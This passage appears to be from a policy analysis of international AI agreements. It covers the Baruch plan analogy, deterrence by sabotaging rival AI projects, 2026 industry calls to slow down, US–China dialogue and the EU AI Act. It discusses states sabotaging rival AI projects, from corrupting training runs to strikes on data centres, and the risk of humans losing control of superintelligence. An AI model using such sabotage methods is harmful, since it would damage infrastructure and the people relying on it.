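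The Soviet Union would therefore have opened its mines and industry to foreigners while the United States still had the bomb. Five days later, the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the reverse order. States would first ban atomic weapons and destroy existing ones within three months, and discuss controls separately. The Soviet government also objected to losing its veto in an organisation where the United States could usually count on a majority, and to outsiders managing part of its economy. In December the commission endorsed the American approach by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan went no further. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in August 1949.

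A different sequence might not have saved the plan, because Stalin had ordered a crash programme in August 1945 and may have been unwilling to accept any terms that left his country without a bomb. But the sequence explains why he could refuse so easily, since the follower had to take a risk first and trust the leader to take its own at the end.

The comparison between nuclear weapons and AI works best for chips, which, like uranium, are physical, scarce and countable. It is poor on timing because an AI lead could be much shorter. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb four years after the United States did, so a two-year sequence of concessions would have finished before the American lead ended. An AI leader that was six to eight months ahead could lose its lead before its turn to concede. It would have to offer something early, and both sides would need steps small enough to match, such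 as each opening one data centre to inspection.

The United States government also owned its bombs, whereas American companies own the leading AI models, so a president could promise only what he could make the companies do. By 1946, governments had seen what the bomb did to Hiroshima, but a government today may doubt that anyone could lose control of AI. A government with that doubt sees less to gain from an agreement, which narrows the range of acceptable terms in the bargaining example.

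### Deterrence by sabotage

States that cannot agree on limits might still restrain each other through threats. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, a situation in which any state that tries to dominate the others through AI can expect its rivals to sabotage the project. A rival could begin by spying and secretly corrupting training runs, then move to open cyberattacks and finally missile strikes on data centres. The paper argues that the major powers are already in this position because AI projects are so easy to damage. To keep the situation stable, it recommends that states make clear which actions would bring which response, build data centres away from cities and be more open about their projects.

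The threat of attack falls mainly on whoever leads, so it gives a follower some power over a race it is losing. The same would be true if China led and the United States were behind. The threat works only if the follower notices the leader's attempt in time and can stop it, and if the leader believes both that the follower would attack and that holding back would prevent an attack.

Suppose a follower has a 50% chance of noticing a leader's bid for dominance and, if it does, a 50% chance of stopping it. The bid then succeeds 75% of the time, so the threat of sabotage deters the leader only if failure would hurt it at least three times as much as success would benefit it. A few months' delay would do far less harm than that. To deter the leader, the follower would need much better intelligence or a threat much worse than a broken data centre, and a nuclear-armed leader could answer such a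 threat with one of its own.

The biggest weakness is probably the lack of a clear line to cross. A laboratory that automates its research may look much the same from outside, whereas a missile launch is visible. A follower could attack a harmless project out of fear, or feign fear when it only wanted to catch up. Sabotage would leave the staff and their knowledge in place, and the developer may have copies of its weights elsewhere. Rendall and colleagues also doubt that a state would attack a nuclear power over research that appears harmless.

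A government that trusted a rival not to dominate it might still want to sabotage the rival's project, out of fear that humans would lose control of a superintelligence. Alexandr Wang, one of the three proponents and now Meta's chief AI officer, wrote in November 2026 that it is hard to imagine humans keeping control of a superintelligence a thousand times smarter than they are, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. But deterrence and inspection require much of the same information. If a state could see that its rival was not close to superintelligence, it would have less reason to attack and more reason to negotiate.

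### The 2026 calls to slow down

Company heads began publicly discussing a negotiated slowdown in September 2026. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on the 12th, Dario Amodei proposed three steps: outside evaluators working inside AI companies, industry-wide coordination on the speed of progress, and global cooperation. Anthropic committed to the first without waiting for others. Sam Altman agreed that developers should pace the frontier and promised that OpenAI would match the commitment on evaluators, while Elon Musk posted "Dario is right" (ANI, *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development*, 2026). Mark Zuckerberg implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary, but said that Meta had delayed one of its own models over safety and security (ETV Bharat, *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns*, 2026).

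These replies only partly fit the bargaining logic. The two leading companies supported a slowdown that would probably keep them in front, and Meta, which is behind, did not. But xAI is also behind, and Musk endorsed it. A post doesn't commit a company to anything, so the evaluators are better evidence of what the companies would accept. The evaluators also make the second step more feasible, since no company would slow down for long without knowing what its competitors had built in private.

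The United States could lose its lead if the second step happens without the third. If American companies halved their pace to 7 points a year and Chinese companies continued at 14, the September gap would close in about 17 months. It would close more slowly if Chinese developers rely on copying American models, because the slowdown would leave them less to copy. American officials who care about the lead would therefore want China in the agreement, or a slowdown much shorter than 17 months.

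President Trump has shown little interest in binding rules. At the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen that November, he said the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation", as VOA reported. But he also said AI had some bad elements and needed watching.

### The US–China dialogue

The two governments nevertheless held an official dialogue on AI in Geneva in May 2024. In September 2026 they held their first AI dialogue within trade negotiations, as Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reported. Vice-Premier He Lifeng and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent led the two sides in New York, according to Wallstreetcn's *商务部：中美双方就人工智能进行了首次对话*.

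Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington led to an agreement between the United States and China a few days later. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) lists a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, with the next round in November, and a channel for communicating about incidents. The White House called the dialogue the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). Its announcement gave no date for opening the channel and left unclear which incidents would justify using it and what each side would have to tell the other (InfoCom, *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ*, 2026).

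Specialists told VOA what a working channel would need. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, said both governments would first have to make their own companies report serious incidents, then agree on a threshold for telling each other and assign technical staff to the task. An AI agent that broke into computers in either country would be a likely trigger. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a think tank, expected the channel to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. His colleague Melanie Sisson distinguished research accidents from deliberate attacks, and said both countries' leaders should quickly learn of an incident affecting nuclear command systems.

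On 10 November Bessent said he also expected the two sides to exchange practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). A leader would find this harder than sharing news of accidents, because a good test for a dangerous capability can reveal what the tester's own models can do. Abiri, who disputed that a lead in AI lasts, goes further in Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), proposing that the two sides next discuss what developers must do before they release a system.

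Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day, Bessent said they had agreed that no major military operation should start without a human involved (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). No written statement from the talks contains this agreement. China's account mentions preventing AI's security risks and keeping the technology under human control, but no limits on military systems (Centrum.cz, *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*). Neither government has said what counts as a major operation or how anyone would monitor compliance (TechRadar, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*).

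UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場* reported that both sides had confirmed the dialogue's next round, a separate meeting, for 27 November. Neither government appears to have published a result or confirmed that the meeting took place. The only clear result from November is therefore a spoken understanding between two presidents, and the main source for it is Bessent's brief account.

On 16 November, three days before the summit, the US Commerce Department acted to protect the American lead by further restricting China's access to advanced chips, including chips in rented data centres abroad. China's Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures, but the Chinese account of the summit still promised more cooperation on AI, as NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War* reported. The following week, China extended its suspension of export curbs on gallium and other critical minerals.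 China, the follower in AI, thus kept talking despite US efforts to hold it back. Hindustan Times suggests that Beijing was relying on Xi's rapport with Trump and saving its retaliation for later, which would make the talks less secure than they look.

### Regulating a leader through its market

A region can also impose rules on a leader based elsewhere. The EU's AI Act covers any developer that puts a general-purpose model on the European market, wherever it is based. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the Act's rules for these models. It can demand documents, test a model, and order a developer to reduce a risk or withdraw the model. It can also fine the developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

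The threat of losing the European market works as long as complying costs a company less than leaving. Suppose a company earns €3 billion a year in Europe. It would accept safety tests that cost €1 billion a year, but not a delay that could lose it a lead worth €20 billion. It might also release the model elsewhere first and in Europe later. Market access is therefore better suited to making a leader test and document its models than to making it stop. The EU AI Act also doesn't cover systems used only for military purposes, and a model that a company uses purely for its own research may never count as being on the market. These are two of the uses that matter most for who controls transformative AI.

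The Act also has narrower aims than a treaty on catastrophic risk would. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (Druzin, Boute and Ramsden, 2025) notes that it doesn't directly address human extinction. But the Commission later published a voluntary code of practice to help developers comply, which includes loss of control among the risks that makers of the most advanced models should assess.

Countries without a leading AI developer can still have influence as suppliers. The Netherlands can affect who gets advanced chips because the Dutch company ASML makes equipment that chip factories need. In a joint statement with China, the Netherlands supported international rules for military AI and a role for the United Nations. Its foreign minister also said that export controls were a Dutch decision and opposed an American bill to tighten them, according to El Balad's *الصين وهولندا تتفقان على تعزيز التعاون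 الدولي لتنظيم الاستخدام العسكري للذكاء الاصطناعي*. An agreement that relied on restricting chips would therefore need Dutch support as well as American and Chinese signatures.

### Agreements that would suit any leader

Some agreements leave the ranking almost unchanged, while others mainly decide who will be ahead.

| Agreement | Effect on the lead | Who would find it hardest to accept |
|---|---|---|
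| Alerts about serious incidents | Almost none | A state with embarrassing incidents to hide |
| Human approval of major military operations | Almost none | A state that relies on acting faster |
| Exchange of testing methods | Small | A leader that wants to hide what its models can do |
| Freeze on training new models | Preserves it | The follower |
| Common ceiling on capability | Eventually removes it | The leader |
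| Equal limit on computing power | Removes any advantage in chips | The state with more chips |

An agreement on incident alerts is the most likely to survive a change of leader, because an accident in either country could harm the other. Agreement on human approval of military operations has also survived political change. In November 2024 President Biden and Xi agreed that humans must control any decision to use nuclear weapons, and two years later a very different American president reached a broader understanding with Xi. Bessent said that the understanding had "nothing to do with competition", but that may not remain true. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a think tank, told VOA that China's army wants AI to speed up its decisions so that it can act before its adversaries. Waiting for human approval would be a greater disadvantage for the country that gained more from speed.

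An equal limit on computing power would most constrain the country with the most chips, which may not be the country with the best model. The United States has far more chips than China, so it would probably object to such a limit even if a Chinese company had overtaken OpenAI and Anthropic with better methods.

International law might already require some restraint from every state. Druzin and his co-authors, all law professors in Hong Kong, base this argument on the right to life and the precautionary principle, under which scientific uncertainty does not excuse a failure to prevent irreversible harm. If they are right, the duty would apply to both China and the United States, whichever led. But a general duty to regulate leaves open how long to test and when to stop, and a leader could adopt rules that barely slowed it down and claim to have met the duty.

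Negotiators could make the harder agreements less dependent on who leads today by tying duties to what a model can do. A rule covering any system able to replace a laboratory's researchers would apply first to the leading companies, whether American or Chinese. China might accept such a rule more readily now than after overtaking the United States, while American companies might accept it more readily after falling behind.
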